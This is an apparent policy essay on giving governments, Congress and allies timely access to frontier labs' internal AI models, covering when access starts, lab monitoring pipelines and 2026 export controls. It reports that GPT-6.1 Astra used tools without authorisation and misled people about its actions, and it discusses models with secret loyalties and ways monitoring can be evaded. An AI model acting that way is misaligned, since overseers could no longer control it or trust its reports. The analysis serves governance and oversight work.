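A designer who wants a balance of power would therefore give the government parity with the lab in fields where a lab could attack the government, and less than parity in fields where the government could attack its own citizens.

### Detecting a plot, defending against it and matching the lab

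An agency can't see what a lab's insiders are doing with a model just by having its own copy. To detect a plot, it would need the lab's records, which are extensive. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

Nobody could read all that without AI, so a strong model helps here. Forethought warns that auditors may miss a secret loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the lab's, or because they can't examine the model's internal workings and training data. Auditors therefore need both a model close to the lab's best and the ability to see inside the lab. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators comes closer to this than operational access does. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its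 research and development* that the company intends to give them access to systems and data comparable to what its employees get. It is uncertain whether the evaluators could keep up. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) treat human oversight's ability to keep pace with automated research as an open question and propose ways to measure it.

Equal access helps most with defence. To protect its networks, a government has to match the lab only in hacking. It also has the source code and the right to change it. But getting the same model on the same day as the lab may still be too late. Suppose the agency in the worked example has 20,000 suspected flaws to deal with in its most important systems. This would take 10 people 100 days, or 50 people 20 days. A hostile insider needs only one serious flaw that the agency hasn't reached yet, so the agency would have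 to start with the systems the insider most wants, preferably before the insider starts looking.

Defenders may not need the plotter's own model. While several labs are close together at the frontier, a government could use a rival lab's model that is nearly as good and less likely to have a secret loyalty to the chief executive of the plotter's lab. This option disappears if one lab pulls far ahead, which is when Forethought considers a coup most likely.

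Access to a lab's model would not be enough for a government to match the lab in every field. The government would also need comparable computing power, people who can use it, and the ability to train successor models, which amounts to having its own frontier lab. It could try to create one by merging the existing labs into a single national project. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other dangers, because no rival would then be advanced enough to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and the army and the civil service would depend on a single supplier.

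## Deciding when access begins

A guarantee of early access has to specify when access begins. There are four main options: the day the lab's own staff begin using the model, the day its abilities pass some threshold, a fixed time before the lab gives it to outsiders, and a fixed time after the lab releases it to the public. In 2026 the US government wrote policies based on the last two. Release dates are convenient because everyone can see them, but tying access to a release usually gives lab insiders a period of exclusive use, and government access may never begin if the lab doesn't release the model.

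### Clocks tied to a release

The Pentagon chose the latest starting point, public release. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with AI vendors so that the forces could have the latest models within 30 days of public release. The rule is headed "AI Model Parity", but the parity is with ordinary customers, and the forces may get a model up to a month after them.

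This is reasonable for the Secretary's purpose. He wanted three million military and civilian staff to have current models rather than ones that were months or years old, and most of them have no use for an unfinished model that is expensive to run. The rule places no duty on the labs, but it makes speed of delivery a main criterion when the Department buys models. That gives labs a reason to deliver their released models promptly, but not to disclose unreleased ones.

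In June, President Trump also measured government access against public access in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Section 4(a) gave the military and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change how they buy AI so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can get. An agency that closed this gap would still be as far behind the labs' internal models as the public is. Section 2(a) is more ambitious and calls for making the most advanced frontier models available "without delay". A generous reading could include internal models, but the section sets no date and relies on partnerships with industry.

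*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, Executive Order 14409, 2026) is the only one of the three that provides for access before release. Section 3 directed officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered frontier models. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Developers could provide access for "up to 30 days" before they planned to release the model to other trusted partners.

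Thirty days is therefore a maximum. A lab could comply by giving officials the model for a single afternoon. The period is also counted back from a date in the lab's own plans, so the lab decides when it starts. The order leaves open whether officials can keep using the model after the period ends, which hardly matters for a test but matters a great deal to an agency that has built its network defence around the model.

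Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May. It had the same clause with 90 days in place of 30. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had described the draft that month as asking for access "at least 90 days before public release", which would have made 90 days a minimum, counted from a later event. The leaked text is better evidence than Axios' description. Trump said he disliked parts of the draft because they might get in the way of America's lead over China.

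If labs' internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, as the America First Policy Institute estimated, the cut from 90 days to 30 made a large difference. A lab that used the whole 90 days would have had to give officials access before its own staff had begun regular work with the model, or delay the release. With 30 days, the staff can use the model for several weeks before officials get access.

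### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) attributed the news to the Wall Street Journal, and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributed it to the New York Times.

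OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who is responsible for safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standard for staying within its permissions. In tests, it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation and was more inclined to mislead people about what it had and had not done.

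While OpenAI still planned an October release, it could have given officials the model under the executive order up to 30 days before its partners got it. Once OpenAI dropped the plan, there was no date to count back from. The Pentagon's 30 days after public release will not begin either, unless OpenAI decides to release the model after all. OpenAI's staff can keep using the model without sharing it for as long as they like, and not depart from either policy. Origo adds that OpenAI may train the underlying model further and build later models from it, so its abilities could stay in use inside the company under another name.

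OpenAI's mathematics model, a second example, was still unreleased three months after its training began. A right that started with release would have given an agency no access to it during that time.

An agency might not want a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because a system that oversteps its permissions and then misreports what it did is a poor choice for work on a ministry's network. If access had begun with the first internal use, officials might have received the model before OpenAI's tests exposed the fault. This is a real drawback of starting early, but it is a reason to send the lab's test results with the model and let the agency decline it. Officials would then know what they had declined, which would leave them much better placed than if they had never heard of the model.

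### What a delay costs

The starting point matters because AI models are improving quickly. METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling roughly every four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80% success rate.

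Suppose that the doubling time is four months and that a government always has the model that lab staff had L months ago. In L months the task length doubles L/4 times, so the lab's current model can handle tasks longer than the government's by a factor of

2^(L/4).

Now take a lab whose staff start using a model on day 0. It gives the model to trusted partners on day 45 and to the public on day 60. (The first of these intervals is invented, and the second is the America First Policy Institute's two months.)

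| When the agency starts using the model | Access lag in months | Lab ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The same day as lab staff | 0 | 1 |
| 30 days before trusted partners | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| The day of public release | 2 | 1.4 |
| 30 days after public release | 3 | 1.7 |
| Eighteen months after lab staff | 18 | 23 |

The government's own delays count too, because the access lag ends only when an agency starts using the model. An agency that has a right to same-day access but spends a month on security approvals is behind by a factor of 1.2. The last row could describe an agency with an outdated contract, or one waiting for a model that the lab has decided not to release.

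The two-month lead is an estimate, and individual models can differ widely from it. o3's release came four months after its announcement, which is twice the estimate even without counting any time staff used the model before the announcement. The America First Policy Institute also thinks the gap between internal and outside models is probably widening, because labs have more recently added a stage of restricted release to trusted partners.

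The factors for long delays depend heavily on the doubling time. With METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, about seven months, the factor for an eighteen-month lag falls from 23 to about 6, while the factor for a two-month lag falls only from 1.4 to 1.2. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but labs release models in steps, so a government two months behind would sometimes be level with the lab and sometimes a whole generation behind.

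METR has less confidence in its latest measurements than in its older ones. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. When a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, METR can tell only that the model's limit lies somewhere beyond them. Applying the four-month doubling to the internal models of late 2026 therefore extends the trend past the point where METR can measure it well.

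A model that handles tasks 1.4 times as long can give its user much more or much less than 1.4 times the power. If the lab's model can do a 14-hour job and the agency's can do a 10-hour one, the agency can often split the longer job in two, or run more copies and keep the best result. A small lead may then hardly matter. It can matter much more in hacking, because a model either finds a way into the system or doesn't, and the newer model may be the first that can. The task-length measure also comes from well-specified tasks, so it is a poor guide to skill at persuasion or political strategy.

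Given these numbers, I don't expect a two- or three-month lag to decide a contest between a state and a lab, but an eighteen-month lag might well. Rules tied to release set no limit on the lag for a model that a lab keeps internal.

### A threshold set at the lab's own best

The America First Policy Institute calls the order's failure to cover internal-only models the "undisclosed-models loophole". One clause lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" qualify as covered frontier models, but the institute finds it unclear whether officials would then get access, or at what stage of development.

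Under its first option, the offices that run the framework could announce that they interpret this clause as entailing immediate access to internal models. This wouldn't need a new order from the President, but labs could still refuse to take part. The second option, a requirement from the President, would extend to models that would probably qualify if tested. The third would replace access with reports, perhaps monthly, on benchmark scores, the computing power that a lab devotes to its internal models, and weaknesses in its security. Similarly, a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

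Under the first two options, access would begin once a model matched the company's best existing model on the classified cyber benchmark, whatever its stage of development. The institute chose this wording to stop companies from avoiding the rule by slightly altering a model or claiming that they don't intend to release that version.

A threshold relative to the company's best model has a clear advantage over a fixed score because it rises as the lab's models improve, while every new model eventually passes a fixed score. The relative threshold can also take effect before staff start regular work with a model (before day 0 in the timeline above), if the model reaches the threshold during training.

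But a lab needs to know when a model has reached the threshold, and the benchmark is classified. If the lab can't run the test itself, officials have to test the model to find out whether they are entitled to it, and they can't test it until the lab hands it over. The institute's wording helps because it includes models likely to qualify, so a lab would have to act on its own forecast. Another solution is to let employees with security clearances run the benchmark inside the lab every few weeks during training.

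Scores also vary from one run of a test to the next. Suppose a company's best model scores 80 and its successor, which is at least as good, happens to score 79. Read literally, the rule would not apply to the successor. A drafter could instead require access to any model that scores within, say, five points of the best. That margin would also make it harder for a lab to avoid the rule by training a model to score just below the cutoff, or by testing it without the tools and prompts that bring out its full ability. It would not address a model that is far better than its predecessor at everything except hacking.

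### What became of the voluntary framework

The institute's first option depended on how officials wrote the framework, which was due by 1 August 2026. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) cites a White House official who said they had finished on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

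The White House decided not to publish the framework, so accounts of its contents come from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the framework provides for secure storage, detailed logs of who used the model, and limits on access by "employees". That word probably means government employees, given the surrounding provisions. If it meant the lab's own staff, the limits would narrow the gap between the lab's access and the government's by restricting staff use of the model while officials had it.

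The reported guidance on timing conflicted with the institute's proposal. People familiar with the discussions told Axios that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, rather than at an early stage. That makes sense for a safety review, since an early model will change and the reviewers would have to start again. But it is too late for an agency that wants to keep up with lab staff.

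Companies were still unsure of the basics a month later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that sources did not know which models the framework covered, who would review them or how to approach the government. One source said the definition amounted to officials telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. This rule is fairly workable between people who trust each other, but a lab that wanted to keep a model to itself could easily claim to have understood it differently.

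Critics have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to regulate such a technology with secret, voluntary rules, Forlini reported, and a coalition from left and right called for publication in September, according to Stan. As of early December, no public version is known. The administration has meanwhile worked on a separate accord that six companies signed on 29 September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a meeting on 3 December at which the parties set dates for internal controls, outside auditors and reviews by board committees. Those commitments concern how companies supervise their models and do not give any agency a model to use.

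### First use inside the lab

Starting the clock when the lab begins using a model itself best serves the purpose of parity, because it ties access directly to the advantage the guarantee is meant to remove. This rule is also the hardest to write, because training does not end on a single day with a single finished model. A lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and staff may try out several while training continues. The lab may then train one checkpoint further for coding and another for research.

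The government should get whichever checkpoint the lab's staff are using for real work, and the lab should replace it on the day they switch to another. Waiting for the final checkpoint could leave the government without a model that is already useful, since OpenAI's mathematics model was solving open problems within weeks of the start of training. Handing over every checkpoint would give the agency too many versions that nobody at the lab uses either. The agency should be free to skip a version, since installing each one takes effort and some will be barely better than the last.

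"Real work" needs a definition too. One common kind of training rewards the model for completing tasks, so it writes programs and operates computers before anyone gives it a job. Counting all of this as real work would start the clock almost on the first day of training, when the model may be useless. But if none of it counted, a lab could collect valuable results, such as proofs or security flaws, and call them by-products of training. A sensible rule is to count the activity as real work if the lab keeps the results and uses them for anything other than improving or testing the model.

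The rule would then have to say how much use is substantial. Counting employees isn't enough on its own, because a threshold of 50 users would miss Forethought's most worrying case, a model that only a few executives can use. Inference compute is a better measure, because a small group that wants large results has to run many copies. The rule might count use as substantial as soon as either 50 employees use the model for company work or it takes up 1% of the lab's inference compute. These numbers are only illustrations, and even the compute threshold would miss a brief, targeted use, such as an executive asking the model for a way to break into a particular network.

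A lab determined to avoid such a rule would have several methods:

- It could divide the work among many slightly different versions, each below the limit. The rule should add up the use of all versions from the same training run.
- It could describe months of use as testing. A cap on the testing period, perhaps two weeks, would limit this.
- It could let staff use an older model that quietly passes difficult questions to the new one, so the rule should count use by any route.
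- It could train the model in an affiliated company, which the rule should treat as part of the lab.

Each repair makes the rule longer and more dependent on the lab's own records, which outsiders would need some way to check. A release date doesn't depend on those records, but waiting for it delays access. A drafter can avoid that delay and still use the release date as a backstop by starting access at whichever comes first: substantial use inside the lab, a score close to the company's best, or 30 days before any outsider receives the model. A lab that concealed its internal use and held down its test scores would still have to give the government access before release. If the lab never released the model, only the first two conditions could trigger access, so for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra the guarantee would depend on how well those conditions were written.

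## Choosing which agencies and branches get access

A lab that must give "the government" a model has to know which offices should get it. The United States has at least eight candidates. Some would use the model for their own work, while others would test it or oversee the offices that use it.

| Body | Main role | What it would do with the model |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Use | Find flaws in the government's classified networks and in foreign networks |
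| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Use | Find flaws in civilian agencies' systems and in software that critical infrastructure depends on |
| Treasury | Use | Secure its own payment and tax systems, and help banks do the same |
| Department of War | Use | Secure weapons and military networks, plan operations and analyse intelligence |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Test | Measure dangerous abilities and report them to other agencies |
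| Congress and its support bodies | Oversee, with some use | Check the executive's claims and secure Congress's own networks |
| Inspectors general | Oversee | Audit how their own agencies use the model |
| Courts | Oversee, case by case | Examine evidence and warrant applications that rely on the model's output |

The Energy Department's laboratories could receive models too, mainly as places to run them.

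CISA has the simplest claim to access for defending networks, because it has no spying operations to support. The NSA defends networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so when it finds a flaw in widely used software, it has a reason to leave the flaw unrepaired. The government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying, but the NSA takes part in those decisions. If both agencies get the model on the same day, at least one will be looking for flaws only to fix them.

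An inspector general is an auditor who works inside an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. To find out whether officials have misused a model, an inspector general needs a record of their requests more than a copy of the model. The President can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025. Courts are more independent, but they act only when someone brings a case, and a person who didn't know that officials had used a model to watch them would not know to sue.

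### Who used what in 2026

In April 2026, two unnamed sources told Axios that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved in February to cut it off. Axios reported two days later that Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 organisations, but not to CISA. The company had only briefed CISA on what the model could do.

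CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), at least seven weeks after the NSA. Anthropic was unveiling Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, at about the same time. The White House's cyber office had still not told CISA clearly how to use Mythos Preview. CISA therefore had formal access to a model that was already out of date, and the access lag may have continued for some time.

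It is less clear what the NSA did with Mythos. The Pentagon says it has used the model to identify vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, in The Decoder, relays a Financial Times report that the NSA was also using it for offensive operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it. But The Decoder's text says only that Mythos "could" be used to break into Chinese or Iranian networks, and Small Wars Journal calls its offensive use unconfirmed. The evidence for defensive use is good, and offensive use is plausible, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job. If the report about the engineers is right, the NSA also had expert help from Anthropic that CISA is not known to have had.

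Treasury wanted Mythos for much the same purpose as CISA. Its chief information officer, Sam Corcos, hoped in mid-April to have the model within days so his staff could look for vulnerabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The Miami Herald reported that the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, emailed Cabinet departments that week to say his office was setting up protections that would let them start using Mythos. The email gave no date and did not promise access. An official then played this down in Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). It is unclear whether Treasury ever got the model.

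After talks with Anthropic about using Claude in classified settings broke down, the Pentagon made deals with other frontier labs for its classified work, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Vedomosti's *CNBC* (2026) lists the seven companies that had signed agreements by May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Pentagon said it wanted to speed up the change to an "AI-first" force. These supply agreements fit the Department's policy of getting new models within 30 days of public release, but they are not known to entitle it to a lab's internal models.

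CAISI's access was for testing. In April it was testing Mythos' hacking ability, according to a Politico report that Reuters relayed but could not confirm in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, after earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The labs also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow tests in classified environments.

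CAISI's access is in some ways the closest any American agency has come to what a guarantee would provide, because CAISI can work with a model before release and with fewer refusals. But CAISI does not defend the nation's networks, so its access is no substitute for CISA's.

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their cyber models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Reuters' account of the Politico report adds that staff on at least three committees had held or requested briefings. No congressional body is known to have used or tested an unreleased model in 2026.

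### Government approval of OpenAI's customers

The executive also gained a say over which private organisations got new models. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers instead of the public. AP (2026) reported that only customers the administration had approved could use it, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that officials were approving them one by one. But OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it simply gave officials a list.

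OpenAI had good reason to treat the administration's request as more than a suggestion, though the White House may be legally correct in denying that it approves releases. OpenAI's launch came two weeks after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, and the Department restored Mythos 5 only for roughly 100 approved organisations, as Quartz (2026) reported.

In July the government launched Gold Eagle, a programme through which agencies and companies exchange information about software flaws. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *백악관, 사이버 보안 민관협력 허브 ‘골드이글’ 출범* reports that Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon built it in consultation with AI companies, which can voluntarily submit models for evaluation. The White House would reportedly control early access through this programme. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration has kept the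 list of trusted partners private. Companies hoping to join were still confused in September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

Many of the objections were commercial. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against abandoning the pro-innovation strategy Trump had announced a year earlier, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said this was how to "crash the U.S. AI market". Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, worried about harm to the competition in which labs keep overtaking each other. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. These are decent arguments against holding models back from customers, but a guarantee of government use does not have to delay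 anyone else's access.

Other critics objected to how much discretion officials had. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model: "No law. No process. No oversight." John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, warned of a future in which a few people control the technology without democratic accountability (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). Their complaint also applies to guaranteed access if only the executive branch gets it.

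### Moving exclusive power to the executive

If only agencies that answer to the President get the models, a guarantee moves exclusive power from one small group to another that also commands the army and the prosecutors.

A guarantee covering every frontier lab would make the imbalance worse than "parity" suggests, because the executive would have every lab's best model while each lab had only its own. The executive could use whichever model was strongest at a given task and check one against another, which no lab could do with its rivals' unreleased models. If officials could also decide which outsiders got early access, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6 Sol, they could keep the models from anyone who might use them to resist the executive.

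The executive branch can get access to the models even without a guarantee. The NSA got Mythos Preview without one while its parent department was in a legal fight with the supplier. An administration can offer contracts and threaten export controls, and agencies with secret budgets can make quiet arrangements. Congress has much less to bargain with, so a guarantee might make more difference to Congress than to the NSA, if Congress is one of the recipients.

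To address the danger, Forethought proposes giving access to both branches and to several parties, and having the recipients monitor one another. Including several parties is essential. In 2026 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, so a model delivered to the congressional leadership would have gone to the President's own party. The rule would have to give the minority party the same rights as the majority.

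American intelligence law has a precedent in the "Gang of Eight", the smallest group in Congress that a President can notify of a covert operation. It consists of the leaders of both parties in each house and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees, so the opposition always has four of the eight places. But these members usually hear about the operation without their staff present, and they can't discuss it with colleagues. With little time and no technical help, they could learn that the NSA had a new model but would have little chance of noticing if someone misused it.

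### What Congress could handle

Giving all 535 members of Congress their own accounts would create many more chances for a leak and add very little oversight, because members have little time to use them. When House members received a briefing on Mythos in the spring, Andy Ogles, the chairman of the subcommittee that planned a hearing on the model, missed it because of a scheduling conflict, as did Delia Ramirez, its top Democrat, according to CyberScoop. A House member can employ at most 18 permanent staff, who also handle everything from farm policy to constituents' passports.

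A shared technical office would be more practical. Congress could put it in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, which has a few thousand staff and works for both parties. The Congressional Research Service also serves both parties, but it mostly writes analysis for members and does not audit agencies. The new office would need to recruit specialists, because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which handled questions of this kind, in 1995.

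The easiest job for such an office would be to secure Congress's own networks, because it would have the right to inspect them and could repair the weaknesses it found. Congress would also not have to let an executive agency search its computers, when part of the aim is to protect Congress from the executive. The courts have the same problem and could use the same arrangement, with their own technical staff in charge.

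The office could also test the executive branch's claims about a model. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic said officials had cited only a vague risk that users could get around the safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an Amazon analysis of research on Fable 5 and told reporters he saw no risks that other public models didn't also pose. But Stamos works for an AI security company and was judging someone else's analysis. A congressional office with access to the model could have tried the reported attacks itself and told both parties the results.

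Monitoring how agencies use a model would take more work, though perhaps less than it seems. Anthropic's automated monitoring leaves only about 50 transcripts a week for a person to read. If a congressional office received a similar number from the agencies, ten analysts could review five each per week, even if each transcript took a full day.

This depends on who controls the software that does the narrowing. If the NSA chose the 50 transcripts, an official who was misusing the model could keep the incriminating ones out. Random checks would catch very little. If one session in 10,000 were abusive, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including an abusive one:

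1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095.

The congressional office would therefore need to filter the complete records itself, using a model strong enough to understand them. This is a better reason to give Congress access than matching the NSA's hacking ability, which Congress should not try to do. It is also a reason to give the office models from more than one lab, in case one model is secretly loyal to the people it is helping to monitor.

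Congress would then have to act on what it found. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house can't cancel an executive action by its own vote. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it held that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom it can remove, in that case the head of the GAO. So a law that let the GAO switch off the NSA's access would probably be unconstitutional. Congress can hold hearings, cut budgets, change the law and impeach, but all of these take weeks or months.

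Shared monitoring would therefore work better against slow abuses than against a sudden seizure of power. If an administration used a model to pick out political opponents for prosecution, it would leave months of records, and the minority could expose the effort before many cases reached trial. But a group that used a model to disable military communications overnight would finish before an analyst reviewed the records. Congress can do more against such a group in advance, by making sure that people outside it have already used the same model to find and fix the flaws it would exploit.

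Giving politicians a strong model also carries risks. Members of both parties could use it to plan their campaigns. Equal access would keep either party from gaining an edge over the other, but it would give every sitting member an advantage over challengers without a comparable model. Forethought proposes making tools for political strategy available to the public where possible, which would largely solve this problem. If the lab is withholding a model from the public, Congress could let the office's staff use it on members' behalf and publish the kinds of work the staff do.

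A guarantee could reasonably start by giving the model to CISA and the NSA on the same day, and to a congressional office that takes requests from both parties on equal terms. Treasury and the rest of the Pentagon could follow once they have specific systems for the model to examine. CAISI should keep its separate access for testing, because its results would help the others decide what they can safely ask the model to do.

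### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created on 4 October 2026 to coordinate his AI strategy, could take up these choices. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to do its work. The charter reportedly allows an extension.

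So far the Force has mainly dealt with accidents. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Clayton called how companies report incidents and how the government responds a central priority, and that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during testing. He wants the labs to keep the government "informed" of each step. At its first meeting the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

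As of early December, the Force has made no known public statement about guaranteeing agencies the use of labs' internal models, or about giving Congress access to them. Under its charter, the Force is to find ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, while industry keeps the main responsibility for managing risks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The named members come from the executive branch, including the Vice President and the defense secretary, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Such a group could easily recommend earlier access for agencies, but it has less reason to request the same access for the President's opponents.

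The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, which will be its main point of contact with the Force. The task force's work is enforcement, including cases against people who misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November to investigate the AI companies. Those majorities will be in office by the time the Force's report is due, and they could write congressional access into law if they had the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

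## Deciding whether allied governments get access

Most frontier labs are American, so an agency in London or Tokyo that wants a new model usually needs the consent of an American company and, in practice, of the American government. A guarantee of government access could leave allies out, include a few of them, or give the model to an international body.

### Home government, allies or an international body

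If only the US government is guaranteed access, allies must wait for Washington to tell them about flaws in software they also use. Access could instead extend to a group of allies modeled on the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with each member using the model on its own networks. A third option is a multilateral body whose own staff could search widely used software for flaws on behalf of all its members. Admitting China to such a body would give this capability to America's main rival, while excluding China would make the body a larger group of allies.

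| Design | Whom it checks | Who stays dependent | Who could misuse or leak the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government only | Lab insiders, and the executive if Congress also gets the model | Every other country | Lab staff and home officials |
| Circle of allies | Lab insiders and the home government | Outsiders, and also members if the home government can cut them off | The same people, plus officials in each member state |
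| Multilateral body | Lab insiders and member governments | All members, on the body and on the lab's home government | The same people as in the first design, plus the body's staff, or officials of every member if each gets accounts |

Suppose that 5,000 lab employees use a model, that each government has 200 users, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking or misusing it in a given year. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one of N people does so is

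1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

The chance of a leak is 39% if only the lab's staff have access. It rises to 41% if the home government also has access, 46% if five allies do too, and 67% if 30 governments in all have accounts. If access instead goes to the home government and a central body with 200 staff, the chance is only 42%. An international body is therefore not necessarily the design most likely to leak.

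If the lab instead allows only 50 employees to use the model, the risk is 0.5% for the lab alone, 2.5% with the home government and 12% with five allies. Sharing adds little risk when thousands of people already use a model, but a lot when only a few executives can. Others also need access most in that second case, as a check on those executives.

Some users pose more risk than others. A foreign intelligence service would look for the member state with the weakest vetting, so one careless ally could add more risk than hundreds of extra users elsewhere.

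### The June 2026 export controls

Foreign access to Anthropic's models was growing in early June. On 2 June, the day of Executive Order 14409, the company announced wider access to Mythos, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. The expansion of Project Glasswing was to reach 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report. Fable 5 followed on 9 June.

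On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter that barred it from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a licence, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The restriction also applied to foreign governments, according to Reuters' *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, but kept its other models available.

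The dispute was about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a demonstration of the suspected bypass had exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but clearly no ally had done anything to cause the cut-off.

European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France shortly afterwards. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive.

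On 26 June Commerce eased the controls on Mythos 5 alone. Fable 5, a weaker model, stayed offline. Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian who worked for one of them could use Mythos 5 again, but the exemption did not cover the Canadian government.

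Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on the release of future models. The agreement therefore gave Washington more influence over later releases. According to Ya Libnan, Commerce can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

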